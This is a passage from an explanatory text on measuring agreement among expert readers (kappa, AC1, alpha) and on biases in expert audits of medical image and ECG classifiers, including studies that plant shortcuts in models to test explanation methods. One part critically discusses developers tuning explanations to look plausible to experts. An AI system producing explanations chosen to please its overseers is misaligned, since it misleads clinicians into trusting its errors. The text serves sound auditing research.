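A high score on one of these measures doesn't imply a high score on the others. For example, two dermatologists may both write that the lesion is darker in image B and pick B as more likely to be melanoma, while the device gives A the higher score. Their disagreement with the device is a finding about the device, and a single "agreement" score for the whole study would hide it.

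### Cohen's kappa and two cases of 92% agreement

Suppose two readers each compare 100 pairs of images and record whether the images in each pair differ in blue-white veil, a rare difference, and in pigment darkness, a common one. For the veil, both readers note a difference in 2 pairs, only the first does in 4, only the second does in another 4, and neither does in 90. For pigment, both note a difference in 46 pairs, only the first does in 4, only the second does in another 4, and neither does in 46.

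In both cases, the readers gave the same answer in 92 of 100 pairs. For the veil, though, nearly all of that agreement comes from pairs in which neither reader reported anything.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected from chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if each reader gave the same number of "yes" answers but assigned them to cases at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

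Each reader noted the veil in 6 of the 100 pairs. If they had answered at random at that rate, both would have said yes in 0.06 × 0.06 of the pairs and no in 0.94 × 0.94, so the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 0.887. The observed agreement was 0.92, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. For pigment, each reader said yes half the time, so $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is (0.92 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.84.

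Statisticians dispute whether the lower value is a fault of the measure. Some argue that the readers were equally careful both times and that kappa is lower because veils are rare. Others argue that agreement really was poor, because the readers between them marked a possible veil in ten pairs and agreed on only two. The second view is closer to what an auditor needs to know, but the value is unstable. If the readers had agreed on one more veil (3 pairs, with 89 blank), kappa would be 0.39, and with one fewer it would be 0.16. Most of the 45 dermoscopic attributes in the dermatology audit's final list were much rarer than pigment, so most of the values in a table of 45 kappas from 100 pairs would be similarly unstable.

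Kappa also falls when one reader notes more differences than the other. If the first reader notes darker pigment in 60 of 100 pairs and the second notes it in 30 of those 60, observed agreement is 70%, chance agreement is 46% and kappa is 0.44. Yet the first reader noted every difference that the second did, and they may have agreed on the direction every time.

Something like this seems to have happened in the audit. Its two readers usually agreed on an attribute's direction but differed in how often they noted it. An auditor should therefore calculate agreement on direction separately, using only the pairs in which both readers noted the attribute.

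### Gwet's AC1 and the argument about chance

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. Kappa treats every answer as if it could have been random. Gwet's assumption is that readers guess only on difficult cases, and that two guesses match half the time. If π is the average share of "yes" answers, AC1 estimates the share of guesses as 4π(1 − π), which is highest when yes and no are equally common. Half of that is the chance agreement:

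$$p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

For the veil, π is 0.06 and $p_e$ is only 0.113, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113)/(1 − 0.113), or 0.91. For pigment, AC1 is 0.84, the same as kappa. With AC1, the readers now appear to agree slightly better on the veil than on pigment.

That may look like a repair, but suppose the two readers had ticked "veil" in 6% of pairs entirely at random. The last column of this table gives the result to expect on average:

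| | Veil | Darker pigment | Veil, ticked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both noted it | 2 | 46 | 0.4 |
| Only reader 1 | 4 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Only reader 2 | 4 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Neither | 90 | 46 | 88.4 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% | 89% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Positive agreement | 33% | 92% | 6% |

Readers who never looked at the pictures would get an AC1 of 0.87. Vach and Gerke (2023) object to this property in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, and warn against describing AC1 values with the verbal labels used for kappa, such as "moderate" or "almost perfect". AC1 is of little use on its own for auditing an unfamiliar attribute, because it can't distinguish informed readings from random ticking. Defenders of AC1 can reply that real specialists don't tick at random, but the audit has to establish whether they are doing better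 than that.

Positive agreement, in the last row, ignores the pairs that neither dermatologist marked. It is twice the number of shared notes divided by the total number of notes, here 4/12. When one dermatologist noted a veil, the other also noted it a third of the time, compared with 6% if the notes were random. So the dermatologists do share some real perception of the veil, though not a reliable one. It is probably best to print the four counts, so that anyone can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

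### More than two readers, and missing ratings

Cohen's kappa works for two readers. For three or more, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa. For each image, they calculate the share of reader pairs that gave the same answer. If two of three dermatologists note brown spots and the third does not, one of the three pairs agrees, so the share is 1/3. The average share over all images is $p_o$. The chance term is calculated from all readers' pooled answers. If 30% of them are "yes" and the rest are "no", it is 0.3² + 0.7², or 0.58.

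Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of ratings for every image, and it treats any two different answers as equally far apart. Krippendorff's alpha relaxes both conditions. It compares disagreements rather than agreements:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An image counts as long as at least two readers rated it. The researcher also chooses how serious each kind of disagreement is, so that on a five-point plausibility scale a 4 against a 5 can count for less than a 1 against a 5.

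The argument about rare attributes also applies to alpha, which is 0.29 for the veil, like kappa. The choice of distances is also disputed, because two teams with identical ratings can report different alphas if they choose different distances. Alpha can be calculated when some ratings are missing, but it can't correct for ratings that are missing for a reason. Readers tend to skip the images they find hardest, and the remaining images are easier to agree on. The dermatology audit lost only about 4% of its images this way, too few to matter much, but auditors who lost 30% should report that figure alongside alpha.

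### Dermatologists and devices on the same pairs

In their audit, DeGrave and colleagues used kappa to measure how well each dermatologist's choice of the more likely melanoma agreed with the device's scores. They calculated it separately for each device and type of image.

These kappas are easier to interpret than most because the chance term is fixed at 0.5. The order of the two images was random, so a dermatologist who guessed would match the device half the time, even if she favored the first or second image. Kappa is therefore twice the raw agreement minus one. A match in 80 of 100 pairs gives 0.6, and a match in 40 gives −0.2. With about 100 pairs, a kappa near zero has a margin of error of about 0.2, so small differences between devices could be due to chance.

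The audit presents the values as bars on a scale from −1 to 1 and doesn't print the numbers. The pattern was:

| Device | Agreement with the dermatologists |
|---|---|
| Scanoma | Best of the five on both dermoscopic and clinical images |
| ModelDerm | Negative kappas on dermoscopic images, poor agreement on clinical ones |
| DeepDerm, SSCD, SIIM-ISIC | General agreement |

A negative kappa means that the dermatologists picked the version that ModelDerm had scored as benign more often than the version it had scored as malignant. This fits the readers' notes, in which ModelDerm's malignant versions of dermoscopic images had lighter pigment. The same two people wrote the notes and answered the melanoma question, so the two are not fully independent evidence. Still, carelessness is unlikely to explain a consistent reversal, because careless answers would pull kappa towards zero.

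ModelDerm was also the least accurate device on dermoscopic images, though some of the others may have trained on those images. Higher kappa didn't always mean higher accuracy. Scanoma ranked first in agreement, but other devices were more accurate, even where overlap with their training data couldn't explain the difference. SIIM-ISIC, for example, was the most accurate on clinical photographs without having trained on any. DeGrave and colleagues call Scanoma's first place in agreement curious and don't explain it.

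This is less surprising given that the dermatologists were comparing two images generated from the same photograph. Nobody can biopsy a generated lesion, so the comparison had no correct answer. The kappa shows whether the changes that raise a device's score also make a lesion look worse to a dermatologist. A device that responds mainly to conspicuous pigment will do well on this measure, even when the pigment misleads dermatologists too, as with the benign lesion that both Scanoma and the audit's dermatologists found suspicious.

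Even on real images with known diagnoses, agreement with an expert is a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose a dermatologist picks the melanoma correctly in 80 of 100 real pairs. A perfect device would match her 80 times, for a kappa of 0.6. A device that copied her every choice would score higher, with a kappa of 1, despite being wrong in 20 pairs.

The dermatologist–device kappa is more useful for showing auditors where to look. A negative or unusually low value means that something in the pictures contradicts ordinary medical judgement, and auditors may be able to find out what from the readers' notes. They can judge the value by comparing it with the kappa between the two dermatologists on the same question. If the dermatologists' kappa with each other is only 0.5, a device with a kappa of 0.45 with each of them agrees with them about as well as a colleague would.

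### Four clinicians and 50 pairs of written explanations

Some of the lowest agreement has been over which explanations experts prefer. Four clinicians compared Yeo and colleagues' feature-based and measurement-based explanations of intensive-care predictions. All four were board-certified specialists with at least ten years of experience. They read one explanation of each kind for each of 50 hospital stays, half of which had a high predicted risk of death. The same language model wrote all the explanations.

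The clinicians saw the two texts in random order and could call a tie. They first judged which text reasoned better in clinical concepts and which would be more useful in deciding what to do next, without knowing how either had been made. After locking those answers, they saw the analysis behind each text and judged which text reported its own analysis more faithfully. (This last question concerns the writing. A text can report an analysis faithfully even if the analysis misrepresents the model.)

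Each cell gives the number of pairs in which the clinician chose the feature-based text, chose the measurement-based text, or called a tie:

| | Clinical concepts | Usefulness | Faithful to its analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1 | 38 / 8 / 4 | 24 / 5 / 21 | 3 / 2 / 45 |
| Clinician 2 | 30 / 20 / 0 | 22 / 22 / 6 | 21 / 29 / 0 |
| Clinician 3 | 30 / 3 / 17 | 23 / 15 / 12 | 14 / 13 / 23 |
| Clinician 4 | 36 / 9 / 5 | 25 / 10 / 15 | 6 / 3 / 41 |
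| Fleiss' kappa | 0.04 | 0.18 | −0.06 |

The kappas are close to zero. Chance agreement on clinical concepts, calculated from the table, is about 51%, so a kappa of 0.04 means that two clinicians gave the same answer about 53% of the time.

Yeo and colleagues attribute this largely to clinicians using ties differently. They argue that the texts were often similar in quality, and that on borderline pairs one clinician calls a tie where another chooses one of the texts. They also acknowledge some genuine disagreement on such pairs.

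The explanation about ties holds up well for the faithfulness question. Clinician 1 called a tie in 45 of 50 pairs and Clinician 2 in none, so they could have agreed on at most 5 pairs. Calculating the same limit for all six pairs of clinicians gives a maximum Fleiss' kappa of about 0.15, so the value of −0.06 is not as bad as it looks.

It explains much less on clinical concepts, where the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.55 and the clinicians reached 0.04. Yeo and colleagues point out that when two clinicians both had a preference on this question, they chose the same text in 68% of comparisons (153 of 226, ranging from 50% to 87% between different pairs of clinicians). But the clinicians chose the feature-based text in 77% of the cases where they had a preference, and two people choosing independently at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. The 68% therefore mostly reflects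 a shared overall preference for the feature-based text, with little sign that the clinicians agreed on which explanation was better for particular patients.

The choice of measure is part of the problem. The three answers are ordered, with a tie in the middle, but Fleiss' kappa treats a tie and a preference as disagreeing just as much as two opposite preferences. Krippendorff's alpha for ordered categories would have been a better fit, though clinicians with opposite preferences would still have counted as disagreeing.

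The study also had a language model judge the same 50 pairs and checked its answers against the clinicians'. On clinical concepts, the model preferred the feature-based text in 33 pairs and the other text in 15, while the majority of clinicians preferred the feature-based text in 39 and the other in 4. But on individual pairs, the model's agreement with the clinicians was close to chance, with an average kappa of −0.03 on concepts, −0.01 on usefulness and 0.08 on faithfulness. So the model might stand in for clinicians to estimate which kind of text they prefer overall, but it would not help predict what a clinician would say about a particular patient.

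### How far specialists agree on ordinary images

Before blaming an explanation method for low agreement, one should know how well specialists agree with each other on the same features in real photographs. For dermoscopy, the classic figures come from an online consensus exercise in which Argenziano, Soyer and colleagues had 40 experienced dermoscopists evaluate images of 108 lesions using several standard diagnostic methods (*Dermoscopy of pigmented skin lesions*, 2003).

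Agreement between the experts on the diagnosis was fair to good, whichever method they used, but agreement on most individual criteria was poor. The average kappa for what to do with the lesion was 0.53. Agreement between each expert's earlier and repeat answers was good to excellent.

Dermatologists can reach the same diagnosis while disagreeing about the signs, even though each is fairly consistent in their own judgments. This suggests that they use different thresholds, for example for how irregular a pigment network must be before it counts as atypical. An auditor who gets a kappa of 0.3 for "atypical pigment network" on counterfactual images may just be measuring dermatologists' usual disagreement about the term.

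Comparing counterfactual pairs should in some ways be easier than completing a standard checklist, because the reader doesn't have to decide how irregular a pigment network must be to count as irregular. She only has to say which of two images has the more irregular network, so two dermatologists with different thresholds can still give the same answer. But she has to notice the difference unprompted, whereas a checklist tells her what to look for. Published agreement figures for one task therefore can't serve as a strict benchmark for the other. It would be better to have the same readers rate a set of real photographs for the same terms, which would add perhaps an hour to each reader's work.

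### Finding the cause of low agreement

Agreement can be low because the readers use vague terms, the pictures are poor, the change is too slight to see reliably, or the readers have different expertise. These causes have different remedies, so the auditors need to work out which apply.

Vague terms are the easiest cause of disagreement to check. Suppose one dermatologist writes "skin grooves" in 20 pairs and the other writes "skin texture" in the same 20 pairs. Kappa is 0 for each term, but it is 1 if the auditors treat the two as one attribute. They should decide which terms to merge before they see how kappa changes, because otherwise they could merge terms just to raise it. If they merged every note into "the skin looks different", agreement might be nearly perfect, but they would learn nothing about the device from it.

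The most informative way to investigate the other causes is to show each reader the same pairs twice. A reader who contradicts herself probably can't see the difference well, so the effect is weak or the picture is bad. A reader who repeats her own answers but disagrees with her colleague has a stable habit of her own, as the 40 dermoscopists did. More images won't resolve that disagreement, but a shared definition with example pictures might.

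Auditors can sort the image pairs by the size of the change to help tell whether agreement is low because the change is hard to see or because the generated images are flawed. If agreement is low when a lesion darkens by 5% but high when it darkens by 20%, the readers understand the term, and the 5% change was near the limit of what they can see. If agreement stays low for large changes, artefacts are a likelier cause. The readers' ratings of real photographs can help to check this, since good agreement on photographs but poor agreement on generated images would suggest a problem with the generator.

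When readers disagree because their expertise differs, agreement is higher within each specialty than between specialties. With two dermoscopy specialists and two general dermatologists, for instance, kappa might be 0.6 within each group and 0.2 between them. DeGrave expects a dermoscopy expert to concentrate on the traditional features of pattern analysis, while experts with other backgrounds might concentrate on different attributes. The remedy is to leave the disagreement in the report, because a general dermatologist who is alone in mentioning the camera's colour cast may be the only one to have noticed the shortcut. Two readers are too few to reveal such a pattern, because any difference between them could come from either expertise or personality.

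Some disagreement will remain because, as DeGrave also mentions, chance affects whether a reader notices an attribute in a given image. Anyone who has read twenty pairs in half an hour will miss some things. These lapses matter less than the other causes of disagreement because they average out over more readings.

### When to average over readers who disagree

The dermatology audit's scores are averages over both readers. Whether that is defensible depends on the claim the average has to support.

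Suppose adding brown spots to the skin raises a device's score in every pair of images, but the spots are faint and each reader notices them in a random 30 of 100 pairs. By chance, both readers will note the spots in 9 pairs, each will note them alone in 21, and neither will in 49. Kappa is then exactly 0, yet both readers have correctly found the attribute, and if every note places the extra spots in the malignant image, both have its direction right. Averaging their counts loses nothing if the claim is only that brown spots tend to accompany malignant predictions, but the notes can't be used to identify which individual photographs were affected.

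Kappa would also be zero if the readers were inventing brown spots, but their notes would then fall about equally on the benign and malignant images, since they can't see which is which. A consistent direction therefore makes the average credible even when kappa is low. It isn't conclusive, because both readers may expect spots on the more suspicious-looking lesion. Testing them on pairs from a classifier trained on shuffled labels would help to reveal that expectation.

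Yeo and colleagues relied on the clinicians' overall preferences rather than on agreement pair by pair. This is reasonable for clinical concepts, because each of the four clinicians individually preferred the feature-based texts. It is slightly less so for usefulness, because Clinician 2 was split 22 to 22. For faithfulness, the majority result was 4 to 4 with 42 ties, which suggests that all four saw no difference, although one of them had picked a side every time.

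Claims about single cases need much more. A standard formula estimates the reliability of the average of k readers from the agreement between individual readers:

$$r_k = \frac{k\kappa}{1+(k-1)\kappa}$$

If kappa is 0.29, as for the veil, the pooled answers of two readers have a reliability of 0.45, and those of ten readers have a reliability of 0.80. At a kappa of 0.04, it would take about 96 clinicians to reach 0.80. The formula is only approximate for answers like these, but it shows why a majority vote of four clinicians is very weak evidence of which explanation was better for a given patient.

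Averaging is misleading when the readers differ systematically. If one dermatologist notes a cooler colour in 60 of 100 pairs and the other never does, the average of 30% describes neither reader. If one finds more hair on the malignant side and the other finds more on the benign side, each in 40 pairs, the audit's rule would list the attribute as "neither", as if the effect varied from image to image. Printing each reader's count beside the average would show the difference, and the auditors would know to recheck those pairs before the engineers start altering photographs.

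## Biases in expert judgement of what a model uses

Readers can agree and still be wrong if their training leads them to the same mistake. Suppose a slight blur raised a mole classifier's score, and the generator also darkened the mole a little. Two dermatologists who expect melanomas to be dark might both report the pigment and miss the blur. Their kappa would be high, and a third dermatologist would probably make the same mistake.

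### From a highlighted region to a reason

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) describes how experts come to misjudge what a model uses. Its example is a heat map for a chest X-ray that a model has labelled as pneumonia. The hot area may contain a cloudy patch, which a radiologist would treat as a sign of pneumonia, but also the edge of the heart, a blood vessel and some texture left by the X-ray machine. The map doesn't show which of these the model used. The radiologist tends to assume it was the cloudy patch, because that is what she would have used.

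If a region of an image influenced the model's output and contains a sign of pneumonia, it doesn't follow that the model used the sign. But a clinician who draws that conclusion feels that she saw it in the image, so she has no reason to check it. Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that current explanations can't justify trusting a prediction about an individual patient. They recommend thorough validation on internal and external data instead.

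Validation is necessary, but it would not have exposed every shortcut in the COVID-19 classifiers, because some of the likely ones also worked at the second set of hospitals. Counterfactual images are a better response because they let the radiologist see which feature changed instead of guessing. For example, the cloudy patch might fade in the version of the image that the model scores lower, while the heart's edge stays the same.

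The clinician still has to guess why the change matters, and her assumptions can influence that guess too. When Google's panel saw the upper lungs grow in images from the race classifier, it suggested the lung disease COPD. This suggestion is labelled "conjecture" in the panel's notes, which Lang and colleagues published with their preprint. According to the notes, COPD came to mind because it is the first thing radiologists normally consider when lungs look enlarged in this way. Researchers rarely report so openly where a published interpretation came from.

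### Why a sensible explanation is weak evidence

Jin and colleagues reject plausibility as a criterion for judging explanations. In Abbaspour Onari and colleagues' summary of the argument, a model's diagnosis should be checked against the real world and human expertise, but an explanation should be checked against the model's own decision process. If a model has learned something that clinicians don't know or wouldn't accept, even a perfectly faithful explanation of it would look wrong to them.

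Jin and colleagues also worry about developers tuning explanations to please experts. People normally expect a convincing explanation to accompany a correct decision. If the explanations look convincing even when the model is wrong, this expectation leads users to trust its errors.

Many researchers still judge explanations by their plausibility. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a review by Salih and colleagues (2024) of 213 studies of explainable AI in cardiology. In 43% of the studies, nobody validated the explanations. In another 37%, researchers only compared them with the medical literature, a check that favours familiar explanations. Clinical experts took part in 11% of the studies.

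Approval ratings have a similar weakness, because they measure which explanations people like, and an unfaithful explanation could receive the same ratings. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, judged only eight of 51 studies to have a low risk of bias. One of the eight was a survey in which 97 clinicians gave Grad-CAM high ratings for understandability and trust. In another of the eight, 118 people without medical expertise rated counterfactual images above two other kinds of explanation for understanding, trust and satisfaction.

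Expert judgement still helps to find faults, since a radiologist who objects when a heatmap highlights the lettering on an image has noticed something worth testing. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 classifiers rely on a shortcut, and that clinicians find the explanations odd for 60 of those 100 and for 180 of the 900 sound ones. Of the 240 classifiers whose explanations seem odd, 25% rely on a shortcut, compared with 10% of all 1,000.

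| | Explanation looks odd | Explanation looks sensible |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on a shortcut | 60 | 40 |
| Sound | 180 | 720 |
| Share relying on a shortcut | 25% | 5% |

An odd explanation raises the chance that a classifier uses a shortcut from 10% to 25%, which is enough to justify a test but far from proof. Auditors who tested only the 240 classifiers with odd explanations would find 60 of the 100 faulty ones.

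Now suppose the developers choose the explanation method that clinicians like best, so that only 10 of the faulty classifiers and 45 of the sound ones have odd explanations. Auditors who test the odd cases would find 10 faulty classifiers. Among the classifiers with sensible explanations, 9.5% would rely on a shortcut, almost the same proportion as before anyone checked the explanations. Plausibility to experts can therefore help to find faults only if nobody has used it to select the explanations, so Jin and colleagues' objection to optimising for it still holds.

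Readers can also record what changed on the form and lock that answer before they judge whether the change makes medical sense. A dermatologist is then less likely to omit a colour cast just because it is irrelevant to diagnosis.

### Counterfactual ECGs that work but make no medical sense

Mozolewski and colleagues distinguish between valid and clinically plausible counterfactuals, which are easy to confuse. A counterfactual is valid if it changes the classifier's output to the intended diagnosis, and clinically plausible if clinicians would recognise the change as physiologically meaningful.

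The study uses electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity from 12 viewpoints called leads. The counterfactuals come from 27 real recordings, each typical of a diagnosis. The simplest method replaces almost all of the patient's recording with one of these. It changed the classifier's output every time, as expected, because the researchers had chosen only recordings that the classifier already labelled correctly.

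Another version lines up the heartbeats with the patient's own and alters 78% of the signal instead of 98%. Its counterfactuals were valid in 81% of cases overall, but this ranged from 99% when the target was a heart attack to 13% when it was hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle. An edit that stays closer to the patient's own signal may be easier to interpret but may fail to change the model's decision.

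Three practitioners with 3 to more than 40 years of experience reading ECGs then reviewed the explanations. For a heart attack, they expected changes in the leads that correspond to the damaged part of the heart. They raised concerns when a counterfactual altered the chest leads in a way that didn't fit any known location of damage. A counterfactual can represent a change that makes no sense for the patient even if, as Mozolewski and colleagues had argued, using real recordings guarantees plausible waveforms.

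The practitioners sometimes objected when the method highlighted unexpected regions, but they also said that some of these regions contained subtle features they might have overlooked. The interviews covered three people and followed no standardised protocol, so they can't show how often either reaction occurs.

For an audit, the two qualities combine as follows:

| | Clinicians find the change sensible | Clinicians don't |
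|---|---|---|
| **Output changes** | The model may use a known sign | Possible shortcut, unfamiliar sign or fault in the generated signal |
| **Output doesn't change** | The model may ignore a sign it should use, or the edit was too small | Little to learn |

An auditor who discards counterfactuals because clinicians find them implausible will lose the cases in the top right cell, where most shortcuts would appear. The Google panel's preselection for physiological plausibility carried this risk. Auditors do need to remove flawed images, but screeners should judge only whether each image could be a real photograph or recording, not whether the change it shows makes medical sense.

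### A medical reason for either direction

Clinicians know so many associations that they can often explain either a finding or its opposite. In the dermatology audit, brown spots on the surrounding skin shifted some devices' predictions toward malignant and others' toward benign. A dermatologist could attribute the first effect to sun exposure and the second to age, because harmless keratoses become more common in older people.

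The direction of hair's effect also varied. DeGrave and colleagues suggest that hair may indicate where on the body a lesion is. This explanation is reasonable, but it would fit an effect in either direction, so neither result supports it.

The clinicians on the Google panel predicted the wrong direction for the corneal arcus, which shows what a reader can learn by committing to a prediction in advance. The panel's discussion of collarbones in the race classifier gives two more examples. Lang and colleagues considered one explanation based on bedside films and another based on a forward curve of the upper spine, which often accompanies low bone density and makes the collarbones appear lower. Both implied the wrong direction, the second because low bone density is less strongly associated with Black patients than with White patients. To their credit, they published both failures. If the attribute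 had gone the other way, either explanation would have looked correct.

The remedy is to have each reader predict how an attribute affects the score before she is told, writing down the direction she expects and her reason. If she does this for 20 attributes, she has only about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right by guessing, so that result would suggest that her medical knowledge helps her predict the model's behaviour. If she gets 11 right, she hasn't shown that she can predict what the model does, even if her explanations are fluent.

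A stricter check is to tell some readers the wrong direction for a few attributes and correct it afterwards. If they explain the false results as convincingly as the true ones, a convincing explanation is only weak evidence that a result is correct. Readers should consent beforehand to a study that includes some false information.

### Shortcuts that nobody has warned about

The lettering in the COVID-19 X-rays was easy to recognise as irrelevant once a heat map had highlighted it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations also work for someone who doesn't know what to look for.

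The researchers planted shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs by adding a mark to training images from only one class. The mark was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the mark to images it had placed in other classes. If more than 85% of its answers switched to the marked class, they counted it as a shortcut model. A normal model's answers had to switch less than 10% of the time for every mark.

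The researchers measured the visual similarity of heat maps on a scale where 1 means identical. On hand X-rays with the tag, the shortcut model's maps were fairly similar to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with averages from 0.65 to 0.81 for four methods. But maps from a normal model, which didn't rely on the tag, also scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against that ideal. A heat map can therefore highlight lettering that the model doesn't use, so an auditor needs a test such as the laterality-marker swap before concluding that the model uses it.

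Someone who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. On these images, the average similarity between the shortcut model's maps and the normal model's was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the shortcut, but the lower figures are hard to interpret. They count as weak similarity by the study's own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. However, maps from two normal models would also differ, and the measure doesn't distinguish that ordinary variation from a sign of the shortcut.

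TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but it struggled to detect the blur even when they tested for it. If an explanation omits the shortcut, even a careful reader cannot identify it from that explanation.

The team also gave explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Each person judged whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group that the model might rely on shortcuts. These are the median ratings:

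| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No group clearly rejected the shortcut model without a warning, and only the group that saw concept scores did so with one. Explanations helped a little even without a warning, since participants who saw any kind of explanation rated the shortcut model 3, compared with 4 for those who saw only predictions. But 3 is a neutral rating, and participants who saw influential training images gave it to good and bad models alike.

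The warning may also have made people suspicious of a sound model, since that model's median fell from 4 to 3 in two of the four groups, although changes this small may be due to chance. An auditor looking for faults could make the same mistake.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the failure may be the viewer's. They trained 100 models with a planted shortcut and 100 without, all on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to predict from a single explanation which kind of model it came from. They tested the classifier on explanations from models it had not seen, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

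For three planted shortcuts, it was right 72% to 83% of the time using heat maps and 80% to 89% using influential training images. On pictures without the shortcut, it was right 84% to 94% of the time when they came from the affected class. When they came from other classes, it was right 71% to 86% of the time using influential training images, but only 59% to 69% using heat maps. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain information about shortcuts in forms that people can't see.

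The comparison with a human auditor isn't quite fair, because the researchers trained the detector on explanations from 140 models, each labelled by whether the model had the same shortcut. The shortcut was unknown only in the sense that nobody had described it. Still, the result suggests that software could help readers detect subtle changes if auditors can build enough faulty models to train it.

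*Mask of Truth* reports a similar dependence in methods for detecting bias in medical images, which often target a single type of bias and require prior knowledge of it. For this reason, DeGrave and colleagues avoided a fixed list of attributes, but they acknowledge that human biases may still obscure patterns unique to AI.

Simple measurements can detect some of what readers miss. Software can compare the average brightness, colour and sharpness of the two images in each counterfactual pair. If the malignant version is slightly blurrier in 180 of 200 pairs, auditors can test whether the model uses blur, even if no dermatologist noted it. Auditors can also give readers a list of common shortcuts, but only after the readers have finished their own notes, because the list may lead them to see faults that aren't there.

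### Anchoring on an earlier answer

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first answer one hears. *Inequity in imaging*, a statement from a European Society of Radiology subcommittee, cites studies in which wrong AI output led radiologists to wrong decisions in mammography, lung-nodule detection and chest X-rays.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

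*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a biased model. In this randomised study, 457 hospital clinicians in the United States read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was the cause. Some of the AI models used in the study were deliberately biased, including one that favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps meant to explain the models' predictions.

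| Help from the model | Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about eleven points. Heat maps recovered about two of those points, a difference that could be due to chance. About two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI models could be systematically biased, so many had no reason to check the maps for bias.

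*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024) compared two types of explanation among 220 physicians who read chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI assistant. Local explanations marked the relevant part of the patient's film, while global ones showed typical examples of the diagnosis from other patients. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were right only 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Physicians also decided faster with local explanations. Marking the patient's own film seems to have made physicians more likely to accept the advice, but to have done little to protect them when it was wrong.

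Heat maps may also add little to advice that is usually right. The review of clinically impactful methods describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The gain from the heat map was a fifth of a scan per surgeon and was not statistically significant. The surgeons saw the conditions in that order, so having already answered may have made them less likely to change their minds when they saw the heat map.

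All four experiments studied clinicians making a diagnosis, and the danger is probably smaller in a well-run audit. A blinded auditor doesn't know which image the device rated malignant, so she can't copy its answer. She also knows that the device may be biased, and she sees hundreds of images. Colour over the bones is harder to dismiss when it appears in fifty heat maps than when it appears in one.

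Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians could see what the biased models were highlighting, but it barely helped them. The lesson that carries over is that showing an expert the evidence isn't enough if she is focused on another question. Adebayo and colleagues' participants did something closer to an audit because they judged the model itself, but they weren't clinicians and the subject was dogs. None of these experiments tested medical experts working through a large, blinded set of counterfactual pairs.

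Auditors are more exposed to anchoring on each other. In the Google review, the clinicians wrote their notes first, partly to help later reviewers understand the anatomy. This helps a social scientist looking at an X-ray, but it also influences what she sees. A compromise is to give later reviewers a labelled diagram of the anatomy and withhold the clinicians' description of the change until they have written their own. In discussion, the chair can ask the most junior person to speak first. The team can measure anchoring by giving only half the reviewers the first note and comparing their descriptions with those of the other half.

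### The limits of one specialty

Experts tend to explain an image with what they know best. Lang and colleagues' supplement describes how panellists first reacted to the bones and collarbones in the race classifier's X-rays. Their ideas were all reasonable, and each was close to the panellist's own field. A research scientist wondered about anatomy or posture, the medical expert thought of bone density and the difference between bedside and standard films, and the socio-technical experts raised nutrition and environmental exposure.

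The experts reacted similarly to dilated retinal veins in smokers. The medical expert saw a known sign of high blood pressure and cardiovascular disease, and linked it to smoking. The socio-technical experts added that social and cultural factors might influence the relationship between smoking and heart health. Their answer broadens the medical expert's without contradicting it, so consulting only the medical expert would have left out possible confounders but would not have led to a wrong description of the image.

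The ECG interviews show this limitation within medicine. The practitioners judged the heart-attack counterfactuals by where damage normally appears, as their training prepares them to do. Someone who knows the recording equipment might instead have asked whether an electrode was in the wrong place, and neither would necessarily think of the other's question.

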